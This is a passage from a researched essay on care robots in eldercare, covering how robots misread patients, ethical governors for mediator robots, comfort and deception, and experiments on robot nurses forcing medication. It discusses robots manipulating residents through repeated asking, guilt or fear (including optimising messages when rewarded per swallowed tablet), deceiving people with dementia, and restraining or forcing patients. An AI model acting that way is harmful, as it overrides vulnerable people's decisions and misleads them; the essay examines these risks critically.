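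A robot can check its understanding by repeating back what it heard and asking whether it is right. This works if the patient will correct a mistake, but someone who has dementia or is merely polite may agree with whatever the robot says. It helps to offer two concrete choices, such as leaving the tablet or fetching more water, and to watch what the patient does next. If she reaches for the tablet, the robot probably misheard her.

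### Reading a face

Human carers misread faces too. Many people in the early stages of Parkinson's disease develop an "expressive mask", a loss of muscle control that leaves the face blank and also affects other nonverbal signals. *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018) cites earlier research in which even experienced caregivers judged patients with a mask to be more depressed, less extroverted and less mentally competent than patients without one.

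The last of these mistakes is dangerous when someone refuses a medicine, because a carer who takes a blank face as a sign of confusion may mistake a considered refusal for a symptom. A robot that learned to recognise emotions from expressive faces would probably make the same mistake, or miss her pain and fear because her face doesn't show the signs it relies on.

A fairly accurate detector can still be wrong most of the time when it reports fear. Suppose 10 out of 200 refusals come from fear, and a robot correctly classifies 90% of the frightened residents and 90% of the calm ones. It will identify nine of the ten frightened residents and raise 19 false alarms among the other 190. Only nine of its 28 alarms, or about a third, will be right.

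If a resident looks frightened, a robot can slow down and check for other evidence, such as a note that she choked last week. It shouldn't announce "You're frightened" based on her expression alone. Comparing her with her usual behaviour would also help, because a blank face is much more informative if she normally smiles when the robot comes in than if her face is always blank.

### What a dementia therapy group wanted from a robot

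A robot can avoid some misunderstandings by attempting less. Wasic, Erzgräber and colleagues (2024), in *What helps, what hinders*, developed uses for a robot in group therapy for people with dementia at a German care home. Sessions lasted about two hours and combined movement, everyday tasks and mental exercises. The robot was about 1.8 metres tall, with a body shaped like a board-game pawn and eyes that gave people somewhere to look. Its hardware was not meant to convey emotion.

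A focus group met four times between September 2017 and June 2019, with ten to twelve people at each meeting. They included a resident with dementia, therapists, a nurse, managers, a doctor, an ethicist and engineers. The group suggested 32 uses for the robot, and the engineers built 13 of them. The team tried these in therapy and showed the group video clips. Members then held up a red card to drop a use, yellow to change it or green to keep it. The robot greeted people, read the news and horoscopes, told jokes, ran karaoke and played a game.

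Most of these activities require little understanding of the person. An unfunny joke does little harm, and a therapist is present to notice if someone is upset. The group discussed 15 ethical topics and regarded deceiving or harming the people with dementia or the therapists as barriers to using the robot. It wanted residents and their representatives to decide about taking part and sharing data. Wasic and colleagues conclude that the robot should not cause irritation or agitation and should be useful to the people in the room.

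The project's strengths included involving a resident with dementia throughout, and the moderator made sure to ask for that resident's opinion of every use. But only one such resident attended each meeting, and scheduling conflicts kept relatives from attending any of them. The clips also blacked out the faces of residents and therapists and kept only the robot's voice, so members who had not been at the session had to judge the robot without seeing or hearing how people responded to it. The project predates modern language models, so it cannot show how residents would respond to a robot that holds open-ended conversations.

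### Empathy on the page and at the bedside

Language models have made the fourth step, finding suitable words, much easier for robots. In studies where people rate written replies to patients' questions, they often rate a chatbot's replies as more empathetic than a clinician's. This is evidence against the claim that a machine can only produce cold or clumsy answers.

But in a study of this kind, the patient has usually done the first two steps already, by noticing what is wrong and typing it out. At the bedside, the robot may have to interpret a patient who says only "I don't want it" and puts a hand on her stomach. The raters are often not the patients, and a reply that impresses a calm reader may be far too long for someone who feels sick. Clinicians' short answers may also reflect a lack of time between appointments rather than a lack of empathy.

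Some of the best responses at a bedside involve hardly any words. A nurse might bring a bowl, sit down, say nothing for a minute, or come back an hour later as she promised. Raters of written replies can't score any of this, however large a difference they find between the chatbot and the clinician. A fairer comparison would have both respond to the same kinds of refusal, then ask the residents whether they felt understood and whether anything was done about what they had said.

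A warm reply can hide a failure. "That sounds really hard, and I'm here for you" suits the sick woman, the frightened woman and the lonely woman about equally well, because it doesn't depend on what is wrong. If the robot then fails to tell the nurse about the nausea, the sick woman gets no help despite the sympathetic reply.

### A robot that steps in between patient and caregiver

Georgia Tech researchers proposed a robot to help patients and caregivers understand each other. In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, Arkin explains that the expressive mask, the loss of facial expression caused by Parkinson's, damages the relationship between patient and caregiver. The robot would watch for a mismatch between their apparent emotions.

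Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, describe the part of this robot that handles serious trouble. They adapted it from a program designed to stop a military robot from using lethal force unlawfully. The military version only had to permit or forbid firing, whereas the mediator has to choose something to say and do. It intervenes in any of these situations:

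- The patient talks much louder than usual for longer than a set time. The robot works out the usual volume in the first few minutes.
- The patient uses more than a set number of foul words.
- The patient talks over the caregiver, other than with sounds such as "uh-huh".
- The patient is silent for too long.
- The patient leaves the chair for too long, according to a pressure sensor in the seat.
- Either person is at risk, judged partly from the patient's medical history.

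The robot responds to shouting, swearing and interrupting by turning its head towards the patient and saying something like "Let's calm down now." If the patient is silent, it remarks that they aren't speaking much and asks whether they feel bad, or it tells a joke. If the patient leaves, it asks them to come back, and if there is a danger, it tells both people to stop. Safety comes before the other rules. The robot also records what it has tried so that it does not repeat an intervention that failed.

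These rules are easy to check, but five of the six monitor only the patient. A caregiver could ignore the patient or talk down to them for the whole session without breaking any of the rules, even though the problem began with caregivers misjudging patients. Parkinson's disease also often weakens the voice, so a robot applying the silence rule could mistake a symptom for reluctance. An occupational therapy expert who reviewed the design warned that the interventions should not blame patients, and Shim and Arkin revised them, but the final version still treats staying until the end of the session as the patient's obligation. In the refusal case, a robot that calls a woman back after she walks away from the tablet has failed to recognise that walking away was her answer.

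*An intervening ethical governor for a robot mediator in patient-caregiver relationship* (Shim, Arkin and Pettinatti, 2017) reports on a working version and its evaluation. According to *Intervening Ethical Governor*, a summary on Shim's website, the researchers programmed a humanoid robot, recorded simulated interventions, showed the videos to people aged 60 or over, and interviewed them about whether the robot had responded appropriately. Such interviews can reveal that a remark sounds rude, but they can't show whether the robot would help in a real session, for example when it tells a patient to calm down and she is already ashamed of losing her temper.

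The later design by Pettinati and Arkin corrects the one-sidedness. It treats the caregiver as the person with more power and has the robot step in when the patient's dignity is threatened. The robot checks whether the caregiver is inattentive or aggressive, for example because she looks away or raises her voice, and if so, it encourages empathy. It also checks whether the patient is withdrawn or hostile, whether either person's words and expressions conflict, and whether replies fit what the other person seems to feel. If it finds none of these problems, it does nothing.

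Pettinati and Arkin cite two experiments from 2015 as signs that a robot can influence how people treat each other. In one, a robot responded aloud to an insult during a group task, which reduced the victim's bad feeling towards the person who made it. In the other, a robotic lamp used nonverbal cues to limit hostility between arguing couples. Pettinati and Arkin were still preparing to test their own design. They planned to have people label the problems in recorded conversations, check whether the program found the same ones, and only then let a robot intervene.

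A present-day language model could supply a better line than "Let's calm down now", but someone or something would still have to detect the problem. The most promising use may be the modest one of helping a nurse notice what a patient is expressing. If a nurse is urging a woman with a blank face and a faint voice to take a tablet, the robot could say, "I think she said it makes her feel sick." The nurse would still make the judgement and could check with the patient at once.

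### Whether a caring answer requires being moved

Many nurses would say that all this leaves out the main reason a nurse answers a frightened woman well, which is that the woman's fear affects the nurse. In their view, a machine that nothing affects can only imitate the answer.

Anne Boykin and Savina Schoenhofer's theory of Nursing as Caring develops this idea systematically. It assumes that people are caring because they are human. In the theory, a nurse enters the patient's world, comes to know her as a particular person, hears her "call for caring", and responds to what matters to her at that moment. *Engaging Robots as Nursing Partners in Caring* (Schoenhofer, van Wynsberghe and Boykin, 2019) explains that the theory avoids the word "need" because the word suggests that the patient lacks something a professional must fix.

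The difference matters when a resident refuses something. A nurse who follows this theory begins by asking what matters to the resident, without assuming that something has gone wrong. The woman who has decided against her tablet wants people to stop treating her decision as a problem.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Aimee van Wynsberghe draw a related distinction, which Coghlan (2021) explains in *Robots and the Possibility of Humanistic Care*. Goal-directed care produces a good outside the activity, while in practice-oriented care part of the good lies in the activity itself. Lifting a patient is mainly goal-directed, because the point is to get her from the bed to the chair. Making eye contact and connecting with her emotionally are practice-oriented. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe think that robots excel at goal-directed care and that practice-oriented care is a job for people.

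A medication round combines goal-directed work with care that is valuable in itself. Getting the right tablet to the right person is goal-directed, and a robot may do it more accurately than a tired nurse. Keeping a frightened woman company may help her take the tablet, but it is worthwhile even if she calms down and still refuses. A care home that counts only swallowed doses will wrongly record that time as wasted.

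One can therefore argue that a caring response answers a particular person, and that a carer has to be moved by that person to give one. On this view, robots cannot give caring responses, however good their words are, because they are not moved by anyone.

Much depends on why the carer has to be moved. If feeling matters because it helps a nurse notice things, a robot might notice them some other way. Feeling is also not always a reliable guide, since the caregivers who misjudged patients with expressive masks presumably had normal human feelings. But being moved may also be part of what the patient receives. The lonely woman wants to matter to somebody, and better sensors would not give her that. Participants in the workshops that *Improving Inclusivity in Robotics Design* describes similarly saw care as "giving and receiving", and they seemed to generally agree that only people could provide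 it.

Nursing theorists disagree about what this means for robots. Schoenhofer and colleagues expect a robot partner to help recognise calls for caring and respond so that the patient feels known and feels that she matters. They say further investigation is needed into whether a robot can achieve the shared presence and mutuality this requires. *Robots and Robotics in Nursing* describes present healthcare robots as needing programming to simulate caring, but leaves open the possibility that they can manifest it.

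*Compassionate Care with Autonomous AI Humanoid Robots in Future Healthcare Delivery* draws on a model by the nursing researcher Tetsuya Tanioka in which robots show an "intent to care" by processing signals from people and adapting their behaviour. This standard is too low, because a robot that sold insurance could also learn about a resident and adapt to her reactions, and nobody would call that caring. To care for her, a robot would at least have to adapt for her good, and in present robots that aim comes from the people who design and configure them.

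Other writers question whether human care should be the standard. *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward*, a study of a hospital robot, argues against treating robots as inert objects or expecting them to replicate people. It describes how they can take on qualities such as liveliness and sociability in use. Patients may value something about a robot that no nurse offers, such as not having to feel like a burden, but that doesn't help a resident who has said she wants a person.

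### Comfort from a machine without feelings

Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck once imagined a "geriatric robot" that asks an old person to tell the same stories again and listens to them. They add, "And it means it." The AI researcher Ipke Wachsmuth, who quotes the passage in *Robots Like Me*, was appalled when he first read it. Coghlan assumes that robots will have no feelings or awareness in the foreseeable future, and so could not mean it, but he still thinks they could provide a kind of humanistic care.

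In what Coghlan calls humanistic care, the carer goes beyond kindness and expresses sympathetic understanding, solidarity with another vulnerable human being, or a sense that the patient is valuable and unique. The patient takes comfort from recognising this. The neurologist Oliver Sacks wrote of the clinician as a fellow traveller through a patient's illness. Coghlan quotes a nurse who treated Ebola patients in full protective clothing and sometimes felt trapped inside the body of a robot. Her patients could not see her face, which particularly distressed children who were there alone.

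He accepts that only human beings can give such care in the full sense. But a robot can express it, much as its face or voice might express sadness it doesn't feel. If a very humanlike robot notices that a patient is miserable, takes her hand and finds the right words, she may be comforted because the gesture vividly recalls what a compassionate person would do. A jacket that squeezes the wearer to calm them works differently, through pressure alone. One patient's imagination is also not enough to make something an expression of care. Someone might feel that a pillow had hugged her back, but a pillow's behaviour gives other people no reason to see it that way.

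The main objection, from Sparrow, is that such comfort depends on deception. He argues that if the patient knows nobody understands her, it is hard to see how an expression of understanding could console her. Coghlan replies that she need not believe the robot feels anything, because she responds to the expression itself and knows that this kind of expression comes from human life. People also find comfort in a stream or a breeze without thinking it cares about them.

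This reply works fairly well for a resident who knows that her carer is a machine. She might enjoy its gentle voice as she enjoys a sad song, and nobody needs to correct her. But if a nurse tells a frightened woman "I understand", the woman learns that someone now knows about her fear and will probably act on it. When a robot says the same words, she can't conclude this unless it has also passed the message on. Otherwise, the words may comfort her but give her no reason to expect help. A robot could avoid this by saying something it can make true, such as "I've told the nurse that you're afraid of choking, and she's coming at eight."

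The comparison with a stream is weakened because the robot talks as if it understands the resident, who has to discount its words each time. Some people will manage this easily, and others will find it irritating or sad. Coghlan acknowledges that many people might not be comforted at all, and that only studies could show how many would be.

The reply fails for a resident who does not know that she is talking to a robot. A woman with dementia might take the robot for a young nurse, or for her niece. She is comforted because she believes that somebody is fond of her, which is what Sparrow objected to. Coghlan claims only that people need not be deceived, and accepts that some may be. Even if the comfort does her good, the false belief may lead her to swallow a tablet to please her niece, or to lie awake waiting for a visitor who does not exist. It is a separate question whether the deception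 is also an affront to her dignity.

His account also conflicts somewhat with what people want from robots in dementia care. It needs a strongly humanlike robot, because a cartoonish one would not evoke human compassion vividly enough. Earlier focus groups, as Wasic and colleagues summarise them, wanted robots to seem warm and friendly without looking too human. A humanlike design also makes the mistake more likely, and Leineweber and colleagues report that several sources consider the risk of deception especially high for people with dementia. The design that best comforts a resident who understands what the robot is may therefore be the worst for one who makes the mistake.

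Many residents understand that the robot is a machine at some times but not at others. A woman may know this at lunch and ask after the robot's mother at bedtime, so telling her once, when it arrives, is not enough. A visibly mechanical body can help by reminding her without anyone having to argue with her. It can also help if the robot does not talk about having a childhood or a family. If she asks whether it is a person, it should say no, even if she would prefer a different answer.

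### When a reminder becomes pressure

A robot that can comfort a resident can also persuade her. Reminding a resident who has forgotten her pill helps her do what she wants. Persuading a resident who has refused it can also be legitimate, since she may not know what the drug is for, and nurses explain such things every day. But it is hard to say when a reminder or an explanation becomes pressure.

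Repetition alone can produce a "yes" that means very little. Suppose a resident does not want her tablet, but each time the robot raises it there is a 20% chance she will give in just to be left alone. After five attempts, the chance that she has given in is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even though she has learned nothing new and still does not want the tablet. A nurse would be unlikely to ask five times, because she has other residents to see. A robot doesn't get tired or embarrassed, so its designers have to limit how often it asks.

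Another attempt is easier to justify if something has changed. The dose may have become more urgent, the resident may have been half asleep earlier, or the nurse may have found a version of the drug that is easier to swallow. If nothing has changed and the robot has already given one reminder and one honest explanation, asking again mostly pressures her to give in.

The choice of words raises a harder problem. "This helps to keep your heart steady" and "You could have a stroke if you skip this" may both be true. But if the risk from one missed dose is tiny, the second sentence is misleading, and it may terrify a woman who is already anxious. A language model can produce many versions of the message and fit them to the resident. If her granddaughter is coming on Sunday, it might say that she will surely want to be well for the visit. A good nurse might say the same. But if designers reward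 the robot for every tablet swallowed, it will come to favour the messages that best get residents to take their tablets, and those may be the ones that make them feel guilty or afraid.

Pressure would take a different form for each of the four women. The woman who has made her decision has already considered the reasons, so arguing further puts pressure on her. If the robot cheerfully encourages the sick woman, it ignores her complaint and may make her sicker. Persuasion can help the frightened woman if the robot gives her accurate information and a safer way to take the drug, but not if it promises that she can't possibly choke. The worst thing the robot could say to the lonely woman is "I'll stay and talk if you take your tablet." She would probably agree, because otherwise she would lose the company.

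A robot's expressions of feeling need the same caution. On Coghlan's account, a gentle tone that comforts a resident is easy to defend, as long as she knows she is talking to a machine. But a robot that says "I'll be so sad if you don't take it" is expressing feeling to get her to take a tablet. The sentence gives her a reason to take it only if she believes the robot can be sad, which is false.

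A care home could detect some of this by measuring more than the number of doses taken, which can rise because residents understand their medicines better or because they have stopped resisting. The robot should also record how many times it asked before each "yes", what it said just before, and whether the resident had given a reason for refusing. If a woman usually agrees only on the fourth attempt, somebody should talk to her about the tablet without the robot in the room.

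## Patient dignity and the overriding of a refusal

A robot that keeps asking a resident to take her tablet until she gives in has overridden her refusal without touching her. A nurse or a machine could also hold her still, hide the tablet in her pudding or tell her it is a sweet. Most nurses would say that each of these violates her dignity, and some would add that a machine violates it just by making decisions about her. The second claim is harder to establish, partly because "dignity" has several meanings.

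### Kinds of dignity

One kind of dignity is the worth that every person has simply as a person, which German writers call *Menschenwürde*. Nobody earns it or can lose it. Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019) note in *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care* that even mass murderers and slaves keep it, however badly they behave or are treated. Another kind varies from day to day, and people mean this kind when they say that somebody has lost her dignity. According to *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* (Felber, Pageau and colleagues, 2021), Amanda Sharkey, who writes on the ethics of care robots, found in 2014 that scholars agreed on this distinction but on little else.

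The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt divides the kind of dignity that can vary into three types. Dignity of merit comes with rank or achievement, and dignity of moral stature comes from living by one's values. Dignity of identity is a person's sense of who she is among other people, which humiliation can damage. If a porter wheels a half-dressed retired judge down a corridor, the judge keeps her achievements and principles, but she may feel that she is no longer the person she was.

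Felber and colleagues use the term social dignity for all the kinds of dignity that can vary, because these depend on how people treat one another. They also borrow a distinction between dignity-of-self, which is self-respect and confidence, and dignity-in-relation, which is the respect other people show in their behaviour. A woman with severe dementia may not notice two carers discussing her bowels as if she weren't there, so her self-respect may not suffer, but the carers are still being disrespectful. Conversely, a proud man may feel humiliated by a nurse who has been perfectly courteous.

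In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept, arguing that it adds nothing to respect for persons and their autonomy. This is nearly true in the refusal case, because a capable resident's right to refuse already rules out forcing the tablet on her. But carers can still demean the woman with severe dementia, even though she may have no decision for them to respect.

Laitinen and colleagues hold that the worth everyone has places demands on others, and that the kind of dignity that varies depends on how well people's conduct and living conditions meet those demands. They discuss the demands to protect people as vulnerable beings with needs, to respect them as agents who decide for themselves, and to engage with them as beings who think and feel. A robot can meet one demand and fail another. Accepting a resident's refusal of a heart drug without comment respects her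 decision but may neglect her health, while continuing to insist serves her health but obstructs her decision. In either case, the robot may fail to engage with her feelings because it does not notice that she is terrified of choking.

### The dignity argument, premise by premise

The nurses' worry about dignity becomes easier to test as an argument:

1. Treating a patient with dignity requires treating her as someone whose reasons and signals count.
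2. A robot that cannot weigh her reasons or respond adequately to her signals does not treat her that way.
3. Care robots cannot weigh reasons or respond adequately.
4. So a care robot's decisions about a patient violate her dignity.

The third premise, which people often leave unstated, is too broad. GenEth's principle let a larger benefit change the robot's decision, and language models can take account of facts that nobody listed in advance. The premise does hold for a talking doll that urges a woman to take her medicine no matter what she replies. So the argument applies at most to particular robots doing particular jobs.

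The first premise is plausible, but "count" is ambiguous. A resident's reasons can count by changing what happens to her. For example, if the tablets make her sick, the next dose waits until a nurse has looked into it. Her reasons can also count *to* somebody who cares that she feels sick. A robot can make her reasons count in the first sense, but it can help with the second only by telling a person who cares. This is a good reason for the robot to pass on even the refusals it accepts.

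The philosophers van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* that a competent response is not enough for respect if nothing in the machine understands the person. They say chatbots imitate the way people talk but lack the moral and rational capacities that genuine respect between persons requires. On their "second-personal" account, part of a person's dignity is her standing to make claims on others, such as "You can't do that to me." A resident who tells a robot to leave her alone is making a claim on something that cannot recognise claims. On this account, the robot doesn't respect her even if it leaves.

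The argument seems right about respect, but it does not show that the robot has violated the patient's dignity. A lift cannot respect anyone either, and it does not insult people by opening its doors. If a robot cannot respect a patient, something good is missing from the exchange. That matters a great deal if she hears from nobody else all day, and very little if the robot has brought her a glass of water between two visits from her daughter.

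Van der Rijt and colleagues call chatbot use "a violation of self-respect" in their subtitle, because people fall into treating the machine as though it were a moral agent. That may be a fair warning to someone who chooses to confide in a chatbot every evening, but it would be harsh on a care home resident who says "please" and "I'm sorry" to the robot her home has given her. If anyone has failed to respect her, it is more likely the people who left her with nobody else to talk to.

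### Who commits the wrong

Laitinen and colleagues explain how a robot can be at odds with a patient's dignity without doing anything wrong. Only moral agents have duties, but there are also standards for how things ought to be. A clock ought to show the right time, but one that doesn't has broken no duty, though its maker or seller may have. Likewise, a robot ought to be one that does not harm people or obstruct their decisions. A robot that forces a drug on a resident causes the kind of harm that would violate the resident's dignity if a person caused it. Responsibility then falls on the people who made, sold, bought, configured and regulated the robot.

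They also distinguish violating someone's dignity, which means breaking a duty not to do something to her, from neglecting it, which means failing to give her help or support that others owe her. A care home that bought a robot able to push tablets into mouths would be preparing to violate its residents' dignity. A home that left a frightened woman alone with a gentle robot for twelve hours would be neglecting her dignity, even if the robot made no mistakes. The argument in premises leaves out this neglect because it covers only the robot's decisions.

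*Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia* (2024) extends the point about institutions. It draws on the philosopher Judith Butler to argue that everyone is vulnerable, but that society makes some people much more vulnerable than others and must therefore address the problem collectively. For example, a woman whose only company at three in the morning is a robot is vulnerable partly because she is ill and partly because someone decided how many nurses to employ.

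### An attentive nurse, a rushed nurse or nobody

People arguing about robots and dignity often compare the machine with a nurse who has time and cares about her patients. Mihailov and Wangmo (2025), in *Does Humanness Matter?*, object that this comparison idealises human contact. They cite evidence of neglect in care homes and Tom Kitwood's work describing how people ignore, intimidate and mock those with dementia and treat them like children.

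Researchers analysed what 27 older people, 17 family carers and 23 professional carers in Switzerland said about the robot Pepper in interviews. Many interviewees described it as cold and doubted that it could form a relationship. But one family carer thought that, in the present care crisis, parents and grandparents might be "very happy to receive care from a robot instead of no care at all".

In the refusal case, how well a robot does depends on what it is compared with. An attentive nurse would learn why the resident doesn't want her tablet and would probably do better than any present robot. A rushed nurse might say "Come on, open up" and put the tablet in her mouth before she has finished objecting. A robot that asks once, waits for the answer and reports it would treat her with more respect than that, or at least its designers would. If the alternative is nobody, she may get no reminder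 and have no one to tell that she feels sick.

But care homes partly choose the alternative to a robot. On a night when two nurses have called in sick, it makes sense to compare the robot with nobody. When the manager plans next year's budget, she can still hire someone, and that comparison would leave out this option.

One older woman in the Swiss interviews said that if Pepper advised her to move, she could still decide whether she wanted to. Mihailov and Wangmo take this as reluctance to accept a robot's authority. It may also mean that some people would find it easier to refuse a robot than a nurse, because they wouldn't worry about disappointing it. A reminder from a machine would then leave her freer than one from a person, as long as the machine could not act on her refusal.

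### What people say about a robot arm

Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues asked nurses, patients and relatives in Germany about a robot arm being developed to help nurses hold and turn bedridden patients (*Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, 2022). They held three online focus groups with sixteen nurses in total, and interviewed four patients and four relatives at a university hospital.

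One patient disliked the idea "that such a soulless being should do all these movements". A nurse thought that patients would feel like items in mass production, because people mostly know robot arms from car factories. A relative feared that the nurse would communicate with the robot instead of the patient. The nurses also worried about their own standing, since the public might conclude that anyone can do nursing.

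The nurse still decides whether to turn the patient and the arm only lifts, so none of these worries is about poor judgement.

A nurse expected employers who had paid a lot for the robot to insist that staff use it. If a patient then refused the robot and asked for two nurses to turn her instead, the staff would have a reason to change her mind that had nothing to do with her welfare.

Nielsen and colleagues set out to find risks, so they asked mainly about undesirable effects, and they asked the patients and relatives only one question on the subject. The patients had watched a short video and had not been turned by the robot themselves. They were all in intensive care and well enough to be interviewed, which excluded people with severe cognitive impairment. The answers show what can worry people, but not how many patients would feel degraded. The researchers also found that participants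 were generally open to the robot. The nurses were most concerned about safety and extra work, while patients and relatives often mentioned the number of staff.

### Washing and the toilet

Most adults wash and use the toilet alone, and many find it humiliating to need someone's help. Felber and colleagues argue that a robot could protect dignity here because people experience it as a tool. A woman who uses a machine to wash is still, in a sense, washing herself, whereas a carer who washes her has to see and touch her. They limit the argument to activities that people prefer to do alone, and they do not want it used to isolate anyone. Meals are different because people usually eat together, and a resident who received all her meals from a friendly robot might feel dehumanised.

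Some of Mihailov and Wangmo's interviewees felt the same way. An older woman said she would rather a robot bathed her than the many different carers who now see her undressed. A family carer described the shame men feel when female staff have to wash them, and said that her mother-in-law would not accept a shower from a male apprentice. "Pepper lathers your back, why not?" she asked. This was a thought experiment, since Pepper is not built to wash anyone. But the reasoning behind it is good, because a robot cannot find a body disgusting or gossip about it afterwards. Mihailov and Wangmo add that a robot does not lose patience when someone with dementia asks the same question for the twentieth time.

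Whether such a robot gives residents privacy depends on how it works. The German nurses worried that cameras might record patients' intimate areas, and about who could see the pictures. If staff can watch the recording, the resident is not alone in the shower, even if it feels that way. The robot also has to do the job properly, unlike the one in Suzhou that rubbed against people's skin.

A bath is also when a nurse may notice a bruise, a pressure sore or sudden weight loss. If a resident prefers to be washed by a robot, the care home could have a nurse bathe her and check her skin once a week and let the robot do the other washes. Another resident may look forward to her bath because it is the only time anyone touches her. Neither preference is more dignified than the other, so someone has to ask each resident what she wants.

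### Experiments on forced medication

Surveys and experiments test more directly how people judge a robot that overrides a refusal. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2022), Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues began with 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. An anthropologist read them a story in which a robot nurse medicates an unwilling patient by force. Most reacted with aversion, fear or discomfort. Many focused so much on the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot.

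When the anthropologist asked the residents how they would feel if a human nurse did the same, some thought it would be worse, because a human would know what she was doing. Many others preferred a human, because a patient can ask her to explain, appeal to her sympathy or get her to check the order with the doctor. They were partly afraid of having nobody to argue with. That fear supports the first premise of the dignity argument, that a patient's reasons must count, but the residents disagreed about whether the robot made matters worse.

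Laakasuo and colleagues then ran experiments with the case in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient who could do without the drug. The nurse is either a woman called Lena or a robot called Lena-Med, and either medicates the patient by force or defies the doctor and respects the refusal. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse on ten items, such as whether the action was morally right or inhumane. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

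People rated the robot lower than the human nurse when both used force. The differences were:

| Participants | What else the researchers varied | How much lower the robot scored for using force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 visitors to a library in Espoo | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Nurse competent or incompetent | 0.58 or 0.68 |
| 267 visitors to a library in Helsinki | Patient alive or dead the next day | 0.56 or 0.70 |
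| 500 people online | Human or AI doctor | About 0.7 |

The paper gives 1.44 for the last experiment, but its test statistic suggests that this figure is the sum of the differences for the two kinds of doctor, so the average difference is about half that.

When the nurse respected the refusal, people approved of the robot about as much as the human, with some exceptions, such as especially high approval for a robot nurse that defied an AI doctor. The extra disapproval of robots that used force was consistent but modest. Its partial eta squared was between 0.02 and 0.06 in the four experiments, meaning it accounted for roughly 2% to 6% of the variation in ratings that the other factors did not explain. Whether the nurse used force mattered more in every experiment, with values from 0.03 to 0.17. In the second experiment, the nurse's competence mattered more than either, at 0.20. People rated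 an incompetent human nurse 0.35 points higher for obeying the doctor than for defying him, presumably because they did not trust her to know better.

The University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals?*, a press release about the research, states that people accept human nurses who overrule a patient but do not accept robots that do so. This claim is too strong, because the experiments measured how favourably people rated the nurse, and nurses who used force scored lower on average than nurses who respected the refusal. The press release also reports that when the patient died of an unrelated illness during the night, people held the human nurse more responsible than the robot.

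*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) calls the difference an "asymmetry effect" and compares it with judgements about rescues at sea. People criticised a rescue robot when it saved two drunks instead of the one innocent victim of the accident they had caused, but they accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. A general dislike of machines making decisions cannot explain why people object to only some of those decisions, because it would lower the ratings of all of them.

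### When the robot insists but does not use force

Psychologists in Portugal adapted the story to be closer to the refusal case. They removed the force and made clear that the patient had no cognitive problems. In their version, a nurse or robot called Lena looks after the patient at home, and the patient refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then says either that she respects the decision, or that she does not accept it and the patient will have to take the medicine.

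The 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, rated the moral acceptability of Lena's behaviour at an average of 5.16 out of 7 when she respected the refusal and 4.54 when she did not (partial eta squared 0.08). Whether Lena was a human or a robot made no detectable difference this time. The robot scored 5.07 for respecting the refusal and 4.54 for rejecting it. Stressing benefits or harms also made no detectable difference to the acceptability ratings.

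The Finnish asymmetry may therefore depend on physical force. If people particularly dislike a machine using force on an unwilling patient, they would have less reason to judge a robot and a nurse differently when both only insist. But the two sets of experiments also differed in country, wording and rating scale, and the Finnish story included a doctor whose orders the nurse could defy. Any of these differences could be the explanation.

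Participants in the later experiment also thought that the Lena who respected the refusal was much warmer, but slightly less competent and less trustworthy, than the one who rejected it. A manufacturer that wanted its robot to seem competent could therefore be tempted to make it firmer with patients, which people would judge less acceptable. Participants attributed more moral responsibility to the human (4.44) than to the robot (3.30), whatever the decision, and this was the largest difference between the two (partial eta squared 0.12).

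### Dignity when the decision is the same

Disapproving of a decision is different from feeling that it has taken away one's dignity. In *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied effects on dignity, comparing human and AI decision-makers in diagnosing patients and allocating medical resources. According to Hospital + Healthcare's *AI in health*, the researchers presented scenarios to more than 470 people and asked whether they felt treated with dignity and respect. Paul Formosa, who with Ryan has defended building moral machines, says in The Medical Republic's *Dignity over data* that people saw AI as dehumanising even when it reached the same decision as a human.

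If the AI and a person make the same decision, a worse result cannot explain why the AI scores lower on dignity. Participants seem to have wanted a person to decide, which is evidence that a correct decision is not all a patient could ask for. They still wanted decisions to use data, and disliked it when data was missing.

The finding only partly applies to a refused tablet. Someone else has to diagnose a patient or decide whether she gets a scarce treatment, but a capable patient decides for herself whether to swallow a tablet. A robot that accepts her answer leaves that decision with her. The situation is closer to those in Formosa and colleagues' study when the robot decides whether her refusal is serious enough to call a nurse.

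### What a written story leaves out

Like the written dilemmas for language models, the Finnish story gives the relevant facts and only two choices, so nobody can ask why the patient objects or come back later. The nurse can respect the patient only by disobeying the doctor, so high ratings may reflect approval of disobedience as well as respect for the refusal. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that their results allow both interpretations.

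They also reply to the objection that stories are too abstract. They obtained the same main result in Finland and online, and earlier researchers who added pictures to a similar story found little change. This is good evidence that the result is stable, but it does not show that patients would react the same way, because the readers were judging what happened to someone else. Adding more readers would not show how a patient feels when a robot tells her she has to take her tablet, or whether she would mind less after a few weeks.

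The participants had also seen few capable talking machines. Laakasuo and colleagues designed their studies in 2015, and the Portuguese team collected its data in early 2021, before chatbots became part of everyday life. People who now talk to chatbots daily may be more willing to accept a robot's insistence, or less willing because they have seen machines state errors confidently.

A better study would follow residents during ordinary medication rounds. Some would have a robot that accepts refusals and reports them, and others a robot that also asks for reasons. Researchers would ask residents the same evening whether they had felt respected, and watch for distress in those who could not answer. Testing a robot that used force would be unethical, so judgements about the use of force will still have to rely on stories.

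### Restraint and "authoritarian robotics"

In 2012 Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey warned that robots which prevent older people from harming themselves could lead to "authoritarian robotics". Help can turn into restraint gradually. A robot that warns a man about a wet floor is helping him, and one that turns off the heat under a pan he has forgotten probably is too. A robot that blocks the doorway to keep him off the wet floor restrains him, even without touching him.

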